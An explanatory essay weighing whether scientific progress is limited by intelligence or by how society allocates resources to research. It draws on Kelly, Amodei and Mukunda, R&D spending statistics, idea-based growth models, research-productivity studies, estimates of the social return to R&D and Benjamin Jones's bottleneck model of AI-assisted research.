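# Is progress limited by intelligence or by how society allocates its resources?

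## What the claim says and how much society spends on research

Scientific and technological progress requires both thinking and resources, such as laboratories, instruments, materials, energy and the money to pay for them. Writers on innovation disagree about which of the two limits progress. Some argue that societies advance at roughly the pace they choose, because they decide how much labour and material goes into research and how much into cars, clothes and holidays. On this view, having more brilliant people would change little unless those decisions changed too. For a long time the debate was among economists and historians. More people have taken an interest since AI companies began to promise very large quantities of intelligence, because the value of that promise depends on how much a shortage of intelligence has limited progress.

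A bakery with one oven illustrates the idea. Suppose the oven is full from four in the morning until noon. Hiring a second excellent baker may improve the bread, but the shop will sell hardly any more of it. A second oven would increase sales far more. The owner had the money to buy one last year but spent it on a long holiday.

Economists call the oven the opportunity cost of the holiday, because it is what the owner gave up by spending the money on the holiday instead of on the best alternative. The marginal return to bakers is the extra bread that one more baker brings when everything else stays the same. Here it is close to zero, even though there would be no bread without bakers. Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A kneading machine and a person who kneads by hand are substitutes, because either can do the other's work.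 In research, the marginal return to intelligence is how much faster progress becomes when thinking ability increases a little and the laboratories, budgets and rules stay the same.

### Three versions of the claim

People use the claim to mean at least three different things, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that intelligence hardly matters. Progress follows spending, and once a society pays for laboratories, someone will make whatever discoveries are possible. It counts against this version when a poorly equipped team beats a rich one through a better idea, or when nobody makes an invention for centuries even though all its parts are available.

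A more cautious version of the claim is that minds matter but are not currently the scarce resource. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, takes this position in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He denies that a lack of cognitive ability is the binding constraint on economic growth, the limit that must be eased before growth can speed up. Fukuyama once heard an engineer from an AI firm suggest that AI would bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. He answers that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in many poor countries armed gangs live off reselling water. This is a good example of knowledge going unused, but it is less relevant to discovery because a city water system needs no new science.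 It would count against this version if more researchers or better AI models clearly sped up progress while equipment budgets stayed flat. It would also count against it if research money went mostly into higher salaries, because that happens when people are the scarce resource.

On the remaining version of the claim, minds and resources are complements, so each limits the value of the other. This version would be wrong if one could substitute for the other for long periods, for instance if thinkers with old instruments kept pace with equally able thinkers who had new ones. Pure mathematics is the obvious place to look for such a case.

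The claim about present scarcity and the claim about complements can both be true. If bakers and ovens are complements, one of them is likely to be scarcer at any given time, and ten years later it may be the other. The two claims have different implications for cheap AI. If minds are not scarce, adding more will achieve little, but if minds and resources are complements, a large supply of cheap AI also makes every laboratory more valuable and strengthens the case for building more.

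### "Thinkism" and its critics

The best-known short statement of the sceptical case is *Thinkism*, which Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published on his blog The Technium in late 2008. Kelly was criticising the idea of the Singularity, in which a machine smarter than any human designs a still smarter one, and technical problems are then solved quickly one after another. He accepted that such a machine was possible, perhaps well before 2045, but expected little to change the day after it appeared. He thought people who expected the Singularity were confusing intelligence with work. Nobody could find out how a cell ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, he argued, because the data needed do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's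 would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly granted that AI would speed science up, possibly by a lot, but he rejected the idea that thinking alone could do it.

Of Kelly's two main examples, only the collider supports the view that society sets the pace of research through its spending, because governments decide whether and when to build one. If research on ageing is held up by how slowly cells metabolise, which nobody decides, there is equal reason to doubt that more intelligence or more money would help much.

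In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the question easier to work with. He proposed discussing the marginal returns to intelligence and asking which other inputs become the limit once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes, in his example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei names five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints that come from human beings and their institutions, and physical law. Societies have some control over these limits. They write the rules for clinical trials, and they can often decide how much data to collect. A larger accelerator, for example, would give particle physicists measurements they lack. Societies cannot change the speed of light or the unpredictability of chaotic systems.

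More money can sometimes speed up research even when natural processes limit how fast each experiment can run, because a laboratory with ten times the budget can run ten experiments at once. This does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and Amodei thinks such sequences may set a minimum time for a project like curing cancer.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, disputes the premise that the number and speed of experiments are fixed. It lists four ways to get results sooner: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run more of them at once, and choose the most useful ones. It argues that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. In the bakery, this is like a baker developing a loaf that bakes in half the time, which gets more bread from the same oven. *Think Twice* also cites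 inventions that came late although the means existed. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded one flew in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator of about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone built gearing of similar complexity.

If those cases are right, they count against the view that intelligence hardly matters. The rest of the reply is weaker than it looks. The ratio of ten experiments to a thousand is a conjecture unsupported by any measurement. The author's best example of faster experimenting is a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, but such a machine is itself expensive. Another example is the Second World War, when, by the author's rough guess, innovation ran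 at three to four times its earlier rate. But the first two causes the author gives are military spending on research and a larger number of trained scientists, which are roughly the causes that someone who thinks resources limit progress would give.

Amodei expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He then expects intelligence to provide ways round many of these limits, such as cell cultures that replace slow animal experiments. He rejects both the idea of instant transformation, which Kelly attacked, and the opposite view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He makes his case in detail for biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress. He thinks more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more,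 for three main reasons. First, a tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Second, the discoveries tend to come years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Third, successful projects are often small and scrappy rather than massively funded.

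These reasons are suggestive, but they do not cleanly separate the effects of talent from those of allocation. The same people may succeed repeatedly partly because funders back those who have succeeded before. Amodei himself blames some of the delays on the scientific community's failure to support promising work. His example is the mRNA vaccine, where the idea and the person were already present but lacked a willing funder.

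In autumn 2026 Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, restated the sceptical case in a Bloomberg column that The Korea Times ran as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He argues that intelligence is most useful where a thinker learns quickly and clearly whether an answer is right, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. OpenAI's models, for example, needed only 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Cancer research gives slower feedback because its experiments involve living systems that take years to respond. People apply intelligence first where feedback is best, so Mukunda reasons that it is less useful for the remaining problems and that its power is unlikely to keep growing. He adds that even the Manhattan Project, despite its famous physicists, spent most of its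 money on factories.

The Navier–Stokes result comes close to the test case for complements, since it needed no laboratory. It did need compute, the computing power AI models run on, so even there thinking depended on a physical resource. One of Mukunda's stories is also evidence against the most sweeping version of the claim. In 1903 Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights better understood what a pilot needs to do, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They succeeded with less money through good thinking and cheap, rapid tests, which is close to what the 2013 reply to Kelly recommends.

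Mukunda quotes Amodei's question with approval, and Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a paper on AI with the same passage before turning to economists' formal models of it. The two camps largely agree on what to ask but disagree about how fixed the inputs other than intelligence are. Mukunda treats slow feedback as a property of the problem, while Amodei expects clever people and machines to build tools that speed it up.

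### How much goes to research, and how much to consumption

The claim that society sets the pace also depends on how much society spends on research now and whether it could spend much more. Official statistics measure current spending fairly well. Research spending here means all public and private spending on research and development, including salaries, equipment and materials. The research share is that spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), describes this ratio as a widely used measure of the priority a country gives research relative to other ways it could invest or consume.

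NCSES estimates that the United States spent $993 billion on research in 2024, and its *Indicators 2026* (2026) puts research spending at 3.4% of GDP. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich market economies, reports a combined share of 2.7%, unchanged since 2020. China's share reached 2.8% in 2025, according to Global Times' *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Korea's R&D spending up 6% year-on-year in 2025* (2026) puts South Korea's at 5.2%.

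| Economy | Research share of GDP | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6.8% | 2024 | OECD |
| South Korea | 5.2% | 2025 | The Korea Times |
| Japan | 3.6% | 2024 | NCSES |
| United States | 3.4% | 2024 | NCSES |
| Germany | 3.1% | 2024 | NCSES |
| China | 2.8% | 2025 | Global Times |
| OECD members together | 2.7% | 2024 | OECD |
| European Union | 2.1% | 2024 | OECD |

The OECD estimates that the world spent $3.8 trillion on research in 2024. The NCSES estimate is $3.48 trillion, based on data that cover only OECD members and selected other economies.

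Much of this money pays for turning existing knowledge into products and processes, rather than for discovery in the ordinary sense. NCSES classes $625 billion of the $937 billion that the United States spent in 2023 as this kind of work, which it calls experimental development. Basic research received $138 billion, about 15% of the total and about 0.5% of GDP. Its share is smaller in China, at 7.08% in 2025 according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026).

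The shares differ threefold between rich economies and change over time, which suggests that they depend a good deal on choice. US federal research funding fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business funding rose from under 1% in the 1960s to 2.54%. OECD data in IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) show that government research budgets across the member countries fell 2.7% in 2025 after inflation, and 7.8% in the United States. In the first half of 2026, research spending by 60 of the world's largest corporate investors was 13.9% higher than a year earlier. Software and computer hardware firms led the rise, while life sciences firms increased their spending by 2%.

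Household consumption is of a different order of size. It came to 67.9% of American GDP in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. For a rounded example, take an economy in which consumption is 68% of output and research 3.5%. One hundredth of consumption is 0.68% of output. If that economy moved it to research, the research share would go from 3.5% to 4.18%, and

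0.68 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.19,

so research spending would rise by about a fifth. In the United States the sum would slightly exceed everything the federal government now spends on research. American households were consuming at a rate of $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, as FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) records, so a hundredth is about $223 billion, or roughly $650 a person. Matching South Korea's research share would take less than 3% of American consumption, and matching Israel's about 5%.

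Consumption shares can move much further than that, but a society that consumes a smaller share of its output still has to decide to put the freed resources into research. The American share fell from 71.9% in 1939 to 48.4% in 1944, though output grew so fast in those years that households gave up less than the percentages suggest. Most of what the war effort took went into weapons and soldiers, not research. In peacetime, Chinese households consumed only 39.6% of GDP in 2023, according to CEIC's *China Private Consumption*. Yet China spends a smaller share of GDP on research than the United States does, because much of what its households do not consume goes into factories, housing and infrastructure.

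A fifth more spending also doesn't mean a fifth more research. Part of the money may go into higher salaries for the same people, unless AI can do some of their work. Prices also differ a great deal between countries, so comparisons of research spending depend on how currencies are converted. Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), a political scientist who writes on science policy, found that the Chinese government's research spending in 2022 was 49% of the American government's at market exchange rates, 86% after the usual adjustment for local prices, and 115% with an adjustment he built for the prices of research itself.

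## Growth theory on moving resources from consumption to research

Suppose a society does move a slice of its consumption into research. How much faster it then progresses, and for how long, depends on what economists call the idea production function, a formula that turns research inputs into a rate of progress. A common form is

dA/dt = δ (sL)^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge. Economists measure it by its effect on output, so 1% more A lets the same workers and machines produce 1% more. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the knowledge added per year. L is the workforce and s is the share working in research, so sL is the number of researchers. If salaries were the only cost of research, s would be roughly the research share of GDP. The constant δ (delta) sets how much an average researcher finds.

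The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding among people doing research at the same time. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles what they discover in a year. When λ is 0.5, doubling the number yields only 1.41 times as much, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus and computers have, while a negative φ means that new discoveries take more work because the easy ones have already been made.

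Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = δ (sL)^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

The formula has no separate term for intelligence. If every researcher became twice as productive a thinker, knowledge would grow as if there were twice as many researchers, but nobody would have to consume less. The formula can therefore show what more research effort achieves, but not whether thinking or equipment is the scarcer part of that effort. Determining that requires a model with a separate term for each.

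### Two models of growth

Paul Romer published a model in 1990 in which λ and φ both equal 1. The A on the right then drops out, and the growth rate is δsL. If a research share of 3% produces 1% growth, a share of 6% produces 2% growth permanently. Economists call this lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect. After a century, the society that doubled its share would have 2.7 times the knowledge it would otherwise have had. This model best fits the view that societies choose their own rate of progress, because they choose s, and s determines the growth rate.

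The result depends on φ being exactly 1. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, note that Romer knew this. He wrote that linearity in A makes unbounded growth possible, and he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

Charles Jones of Stanford University (not Benjamin Jones of Northwestern, who has written on AI) saw a problem with the other part of the formula. If growth equals δsL, more researchers should mean faster growth, and rich countries had added many. The fraction of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1% (Jones 2002), but growth did not triple. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones concluded that the record of industrialised countries contradicts Romer's prediction, and proposed a modified model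 that fits the record.

In the modified model φ is below 1, so a larger stock of knowledge makes a given percentage improvement harder to achieve. Growth can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction for g rise at the same rate. With s fixed and the workforce growing at rate n, the top rises at λn. The bottom rises at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn ÷ (1−φ)

and s has disappeared. A larger research share speeds growth up for a while, but the faster growth enlarges A sooner, and the larger A slows growth down again. What remains is a level effect: the society is richer by a fixed percentage for ever, and in the long run grows no faster than before. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, finds the same fork in idea-based models generally, where a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

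In Jones's model, whether intelligence or resource allocation limits progress therefore depends on the time span. Over the long run, growth depends on how fast the number of researchers can increase. Moving resources from consumption to research can't raise that rate permanently, because the share of the workforce doing research can't exceed 100%. Over a few decades, though, such a shift may matter a great deal.

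Romer and Jones wrote these formulas with people as the input. In 1991, Luis Rivera-Batiz and Romer published a variant in which research uses up goods that people could have consumed, which is closer to the trade-off between cars and laboratories. The variant adds some feedback, because new knowledge raises output and the same share of a larger output pays for more research. Jones and John Williams, an economist at the Federal Reserve, use this version in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999) and report that their results change little if labour is the only input that researchers pay for. They assume that labour and machines combine in research as they do in the rest of the economy. A unit of output can therefore become a microscope or a chemist as easily as a car, so the variant leaves out any special shortage of either.

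### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Only data can show whether φ is 1 or less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided growth rates by research effort, a ratio they call research productivity. If Romer's assumption held, this ratio would stay constant, but they found it falling almost everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

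In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the economy has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same rate.

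Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" in these figures by dividing all research spending, on equipment as well as people, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, not a headcount. This is sensible for their purpose, but it means the decline shows only that a given amount of research spending produces less growth. The cause could be harder problems, scientists short of instruments, or both.

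Research productivity fell steeply in most of the individual cases. For seed yields, it fell by about 5% a year. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. But the same measure had risen in the previous decade, and one of the two measures for cotton rose over the whole period. Ideas in a field can apparently get easier to find before they get harder.

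φ also varies a lot. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1−φ at 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips. Each doubling of productivity therefore multiplies the research needed for the next percentage gain by more than ten in the whole economy, but raises it by only about 15% in chips. Chip research became 18 times harder because the industry went through more than 20 doublings, not because improvements in chips were unusually hard to find.

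Some economists tried to defend Romer's conclusion by supposing that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. If research per product stays constant, so does growth, and devoting a larger share of resources to research would still raise growth permanently. Bloom and colleagues collected data on single crops, diseases and firms largely to test this idea. They found that research effort had mostly risen steeply within these narrow categories too, but growth had not sped up as it would have if research productivity had stayed constant.

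This doesn't mean that ideas are about to run out. In a 2017 research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, members of the team compare ideas to oil. Geologists kept forecasting a peak, and drillers kept finding more at a higher cost. The researchers argue that what matters is the cost of finding new ideas and how much society is willing to spend on it. That comes close to the view that allocation determines the rate of progress, except that the cost keeps rising.

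Fort and colleagues dispute the premise. They studied separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents to measure ideas. They matched patent records to census data on all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. The percentage increase in a firm's patents associated with a 1% increase in its research spending (the elasticity) rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. The growth that firms have in common, regardless of what they patent, fell, especially after 2002.

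Fort and colleagues concede that patents are an imperfect measure. Unpatented ideas may matter more for growth, and may be the ones that have become harder to find. Their estimates also don't prove cause and effect. But their data extend beyond the stock-market-listed firms that supplied the firm-level data for Bloom and colleagues. Patents per dollar did fall among listed firms, but those firms' share of American patents shrank from 63% to 55%.

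Part of the disagreement is over how to measure ideas. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If each patent instead adds a fixed amount to productivity, patents per dollar can rise while percentage growth per dollar falls. Both teams start from the same broad fact, since the census data also show research inputs tripling after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

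Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, explains in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that what would help depends on which account is right. If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth needs more researchers, human or artificial. If Fort and colleagues are right, extra ideas may achieve little because they spread slowly from the best firms to the rest, because fewer people start companies, or because large incumbents use political connections to hold off rivals. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, moving resources from consumption to research would raise the number of patents more than it raised incomes.

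### Doubling the research share

Jones's formula, with a value of 1−φ close to the estimate for the whole economy, shows what the past relationship between research and growth would imply for a change in s. Take λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3, and let the workforce grow by 3% a year, so that long-run growth is 3 ÷ 3 = 1%. One day the society doubles its research share from 3% to 6%. Growth doubles at once, to 2%. Let R be knowledge relative to where it would have been without the change. Growth at any later moment is 2% ÷ R³, and solving for R gives

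R³ = 2 − e^(−0.03t)

with t in years. R starts at 1 and approaches the cube root of 2, which is about 1.26. Meanwhile the part of the workforce that produces things to consume has shrunk from 97% to 94%, so consumption starts 3.1% below its old path.

| Years after the change | Growth rate | Knowledge against old path | Consumption against old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | equal | −3.1% |
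| 10 | 1.6% | +8% | +5% |
| 25 | 1.3% | +15% | +12% |
| 50 | 1.1% | +21% | +17% |
| In the end | 1.0% | +26% | +22% |

Consumption catches up with its old path after about three and a half years. Growth falls to 1.5 times its old rate after about 14 years and then gradually returns to 1%. Doubling research effort brings a permanent gain of 26%, which means that the society reaches every later level of knowledge about 23 years earlier than it otherwise would. A research workforce growing at 3% a year takes the same time to double.

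In Romer's model, knowledge would be 10.5% ahead after ten years, compared with 8% in this one. So a decade of data after a rise in funding would hardly show whether the increase in growth was permanent or temporary.

If researchers get in each other's way and λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises growth to only 1.41%. With 1−φ still at 3, knowledge ends up 12% higher and consumption takes about nine years to recover. But these values no longer fit the starting point, because 1% growth would require the workforce to grow by 6% a year. To keep both 1% growth and a 3% workforce increase, 1−φ must fall to 1.5. Knowledge then ends up 26% higher again, because the final gain depends only on the ratio of λ to 1−φ, which past growth determines. The gain arrives more slowly, with half of it taking about 44 years instead of 20, and consumption returns to its old path after about eight years.

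The example makes several favorable assumptions, and relaxing any of them delays or shrinks the gain. It assumes that new knowledge reaches every workplace immediately and that firms can use it without buying new machines. It also assumes that the extra researchers switch jobs overnight, are as able as existing researchers, and already have laboratories to work in. If the money mostly went into higher salaries instead of more researchers, s would hardly change.

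The assumption about the workforce also matters. Jones and Williams estimate that the American labour force grew 1.44% a year between 1948 and 1997. Dividing that by 3 gives long-run growth of about half of 1%, well below the actual American rate. The rest had to come from a rising research share or from better-educated workers. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Jones 2014) attributes more than three quarters of American growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity. Most of the growth in those decades therefore came from successive level effects, which is good evidence that such effects can be large, but this can't continue indefinitely. Jones expects growth to slow as both trends level off, although new researchers in China and India could postpone this for a few decades, and machines that do people's work could change the outcome altogether.

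### How large the share should be

Spillovers are the usual explanation for why societies have not already made an investment that would repay its cost within ten years. A firm that pays for research bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit. The social return, which is the gain to everyone from a unit of spending, also includes what customers gain beyond the price they pay, what competitors gain by copying, and what later inventors gain by building on the result. For example, satellite navigation depends on general relativity, but Einstein received no fees from that use.

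Markets can also spend too much on research. Several firms may race for the same patent when society needs only one of them to succeed. A slightly better product may earn its maker large profits, mainly at a rival's expense. Theory alone can't determine whether markets spend too much or too little overall, so Jones and Williams quantified each effect in a model of the whole economy, with an interest rate of 7%. The research share would rise by 140% if inventors could collect everything their inventions were worth to buyers, and by 16% to 36% if they earned something for helping later researchers. It would fall by 24% if firms weren't rewarded for capturing rivals' profits. Making firms pay for duplication would halve it, assuming λ is 0.5.

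On balance, the model economy spends too little on research. The best share of output is 1.7 times the market's when λ is 0.5 and 2.6 times when λ is 1. The economy overspends only when duplication is severe and interest rates are high. However, the model's market devotes 6.6% of output to research, about three times the 2.2% that American industry recorded. Official statistics probably miss some research, as Jones and Williams point out, but that is a large gap to explain this way.

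Jones and Williams used a more direct method in an earlier paper, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1997). They imagine a society that moves one unit of output from consumption to research this year. Next year it cuts research by just enough to bring knowledge back to its old path, and consumes the proceeds. The extra consumption is the social return. They show that the standard statistical studies, which compare productivity growth across industries with different research spending, come close to measuring this return and if anything understate it.

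Those studies put the return at about 30% a year at the low end. In the formula, the return falls as the share rises, and a society should keep adding research until the return is no better than that on other investments, about 7%. Ignoring duplication,

best share ÷ actual share ≈ 30 ÷ 7 ≈ 4

so the best amount is at least four times the actual amount. The journal version of 1998 gave a more cautious range of two to four times. The estimate is for applied research by firms, and four times 2.2% is about 9% of output. Paying for the increase out of household spending would take roughly a tenth of American consumption.

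Many studies support the 30% return, but extrapolating from it to a fourfold increase depends on the shape of the formula. The studies compare firms and industries near today's level of research, and nobody has observed a large economy that spends 9% of its output on research.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid industry comparisons altogether. (This Jones is Benjamin Jones, and his co-author is Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.) They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. Every later improvement arrives a year late. The country saves one year of research spending, x, which as a share of income y is about 2.7%. In return it is poorer in every later year by one year's growth, g, about 1.8%. A permanent loss of 1.8% has a present value of g/r, where r is the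 discount rate, the annual rate at which people value future income less than present income. With r at 5%,

(g/r) ÷ (x/y) = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

The method gives $13.30 of benefits for each dollar of research. Because it uses total spending and total growth, it accounts for failed projects, duplication and captured profits without estimating any of them separately. But it also attributes all growth to research, which overstates the benefits, so Jones and Summers work through corrections one at a time.

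| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Yearly rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| A third of growth comes from added capital | $8.90 | 44% |
| Net private investment counts as a cost | $5.30 | 27% |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 | 20% |

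Jones and Summers use 6.5 years as a mid-range estimate of the delay, averaged over development, applied research and basic research. With that delay, consumption in the doubling example would take about ten years to recover instead of three and a half.

The capital correction is the most important. A better microprocessor is useless until someone builds it into machines, so part of the apparent return to research is a joint return to research and investment. If new ideas need new equipment throughout the economy, society has to move resources from consumption to factories as well as laboratories.

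Other corrections raise the figure. Official statistics tend to miss improvements in the quality of goods, and GDP leaves out most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers think that reasonable corrections for these omissions can bring the benefit to $10 or even $20 per dollar. But if half of all productivity growth came from experience on the job and cost nothing, the lowest figure in the table would halve to $2.

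A harder objection is that all these numbers are averages, while a decision to consume less and research more depends on what the next billion dollars would achieve. Research as a whole can be very valuable even if the last billion achieves nothing. Jones and Summers reply that studies of firms and of public medical research have also found high returns to added spending. They also argue that nobody can reliably rank research projects in advance. In one study of a venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores barely predicted how start-ups would later perform. If funders can't tell good projects from bad ones, the next project should be about as good as the average one. This is plausible for basic research, but less so for a drug company choosing between a nearly finished medicine and one that is unlikely to work.

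Their last reply uses the idea production function itself. In Romer's model the marginal return equals the average, because twice the research always brings twice the growth. In Jones's, the average return has to be multiplied by

λ ÷ (1 + (λ − φ) × g/r)

For values of φ between −0.75 and 0.75, Jones and Summers get marginal benefits of $3.70 to $11.40 per dollar. They assume that research effort grows 2% a year, the same rate as the American labour force, but Bloom and colleagues measured 4.3%, which suggests that φ is closer to −2. Putting φ = −2 and λ = 1 into the formula gives a factor of 0.48 and a marginal benefit of about $6.40. With λ = 0.5 instead, the benefit is about $3.50.

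Multiplying these figures by the harshest capital correction, 0.3, leaves $1.90 in the first case and just over $1, close to breaking even, in the second. That correction is too severe, because research that produces less knowledge per dollar also requires less new machinery. The next dollar of research is a doubtful investment only if heavy duplication, rapidly rising difficulty and the full cost of new capital all apply at once. This assumes that the dollar can pay for people and equipment as good as those already at work.

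## Bottleneck models of what extra intelligence is worth

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) distinguishes between people and machines, unlike the growth formulas of Romer and Charles Jones. It treats research as a long list of tasks. To design a cancer drug, for example, a team has to find the mutation behind the tumour, work out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. The model assumes that people can do every task and that machines, which include centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI, can do some of them.

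### How slow tasks set the pace

The rate of progress depends on an average of the output at all the tasks:

dZ/dt = ζ Z^φ × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of a solar cell or survival from a disease. The variable r is the output at a single task, ζ (zeta) is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects new progress, as in the growth formulas. The parameter θ (theta) sets how heavily the weakest tasks count.

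If a project has two equally important tasks with outputs of 1 and 9, the formula gives their ordinary average, 5, when θ is 1. Strength at one task then fully makes up for weakness at the other. The result drops to 3 when θ is 0 and to 1.8 when θ is −1. As θ falls further, the result approaches 1, the output of the weaker task. Jones assumes that θ is below 0, so any task can become a bottleneck, holding back the whole project however much the other tasks improve.

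Most of his examples use θ = −1, which gives a harmonic average. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 go on analysis and 30 on waiting for an instrument. If the analysis becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 30 days. That is 3.3 times as fast as before, and no improvement in analysis can make it faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The speed of the whole system is a harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, weighted by how much of the work each part does.

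Teams in the model also have a budget, and they divide it among the tasks in the way that brings the fastest progress. When θ is −1, a well-divided budget gives each group of tasks the same share of the money as it takes of the time. Let s be the share that goes on machines. If machines become infinitely good at what they do, their tasks stop taking any time, and only 1 − s of the original time remains. The team can also move the money it spent on machines to the remaining tasks, which used to get only 1 − s of the budget and now get all of it. The extra money cuts the remaining time by the factor 1 − s again, so progress becomes

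1 ÷ (1 − s)²

times as fast.

### What infinitely capable machines could achieve

American and OECD statistics put salaries at about two thirds of research spending, so Jones often sets s at one third. Improving machines at the tasks they already do could then make progress at most 1 ÷ (2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. Most of that gain comes early. By the same method, machines ten times as good make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as good make it 2.0 times as fast.

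The limit of 2.25 is too high, because the third of spending that doesn't go on salaries also pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the present machine tasks, s in the formula falls to one sixth and the limit falls to 1.44. The limit rises if AI also takes over work that people do now. If people keep a share ρ (rho) of their present tasks, the limit becomes 1 ÷ (2ρ/3)².

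| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All present machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All of those and 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| All of those and 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| All of those and 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working at many times human speed. In Jones's model, they would speed up progress tenfold only if they could take over about half of what human researchers do. A tenfold speed-up requires AI roughly a hundred times as good as present machines if it takes over 60% of human tasks, but only ten times as good if it takes over 80%.

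Automation speeds up progress less when the machines are mediocre. In one of Jones's examples, machines do half of all tasks but take a third of the spending, because they do four times as much per dollar as people. If equally productive machines did the other half too, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

The limits in the table all assume a fixed research budget. Progress in the model is proportional to that budget, whatever θ is. This corresponds to a λ of 1 in the growth formulas, with no crowding among researchers. A society can therefore exceed any of these limits by spending more.

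The limits also describe the immediate speed-up, which fades if each improvement makes the next one harder. If 1−φ is 3, as in the earlier example of doubling the research share, making research permanently 2.25 times as productive would eventually leave knowledge 31% above its old path. Jones points out that even modest accelerations can matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, roughly the effect of a factor of 1.44, living standards after 150 years would be 50 times their starting level. But this assumes that the acceleration lasts. If it faded at the same rate as in the doubling example, the eventual gain would be 13%.

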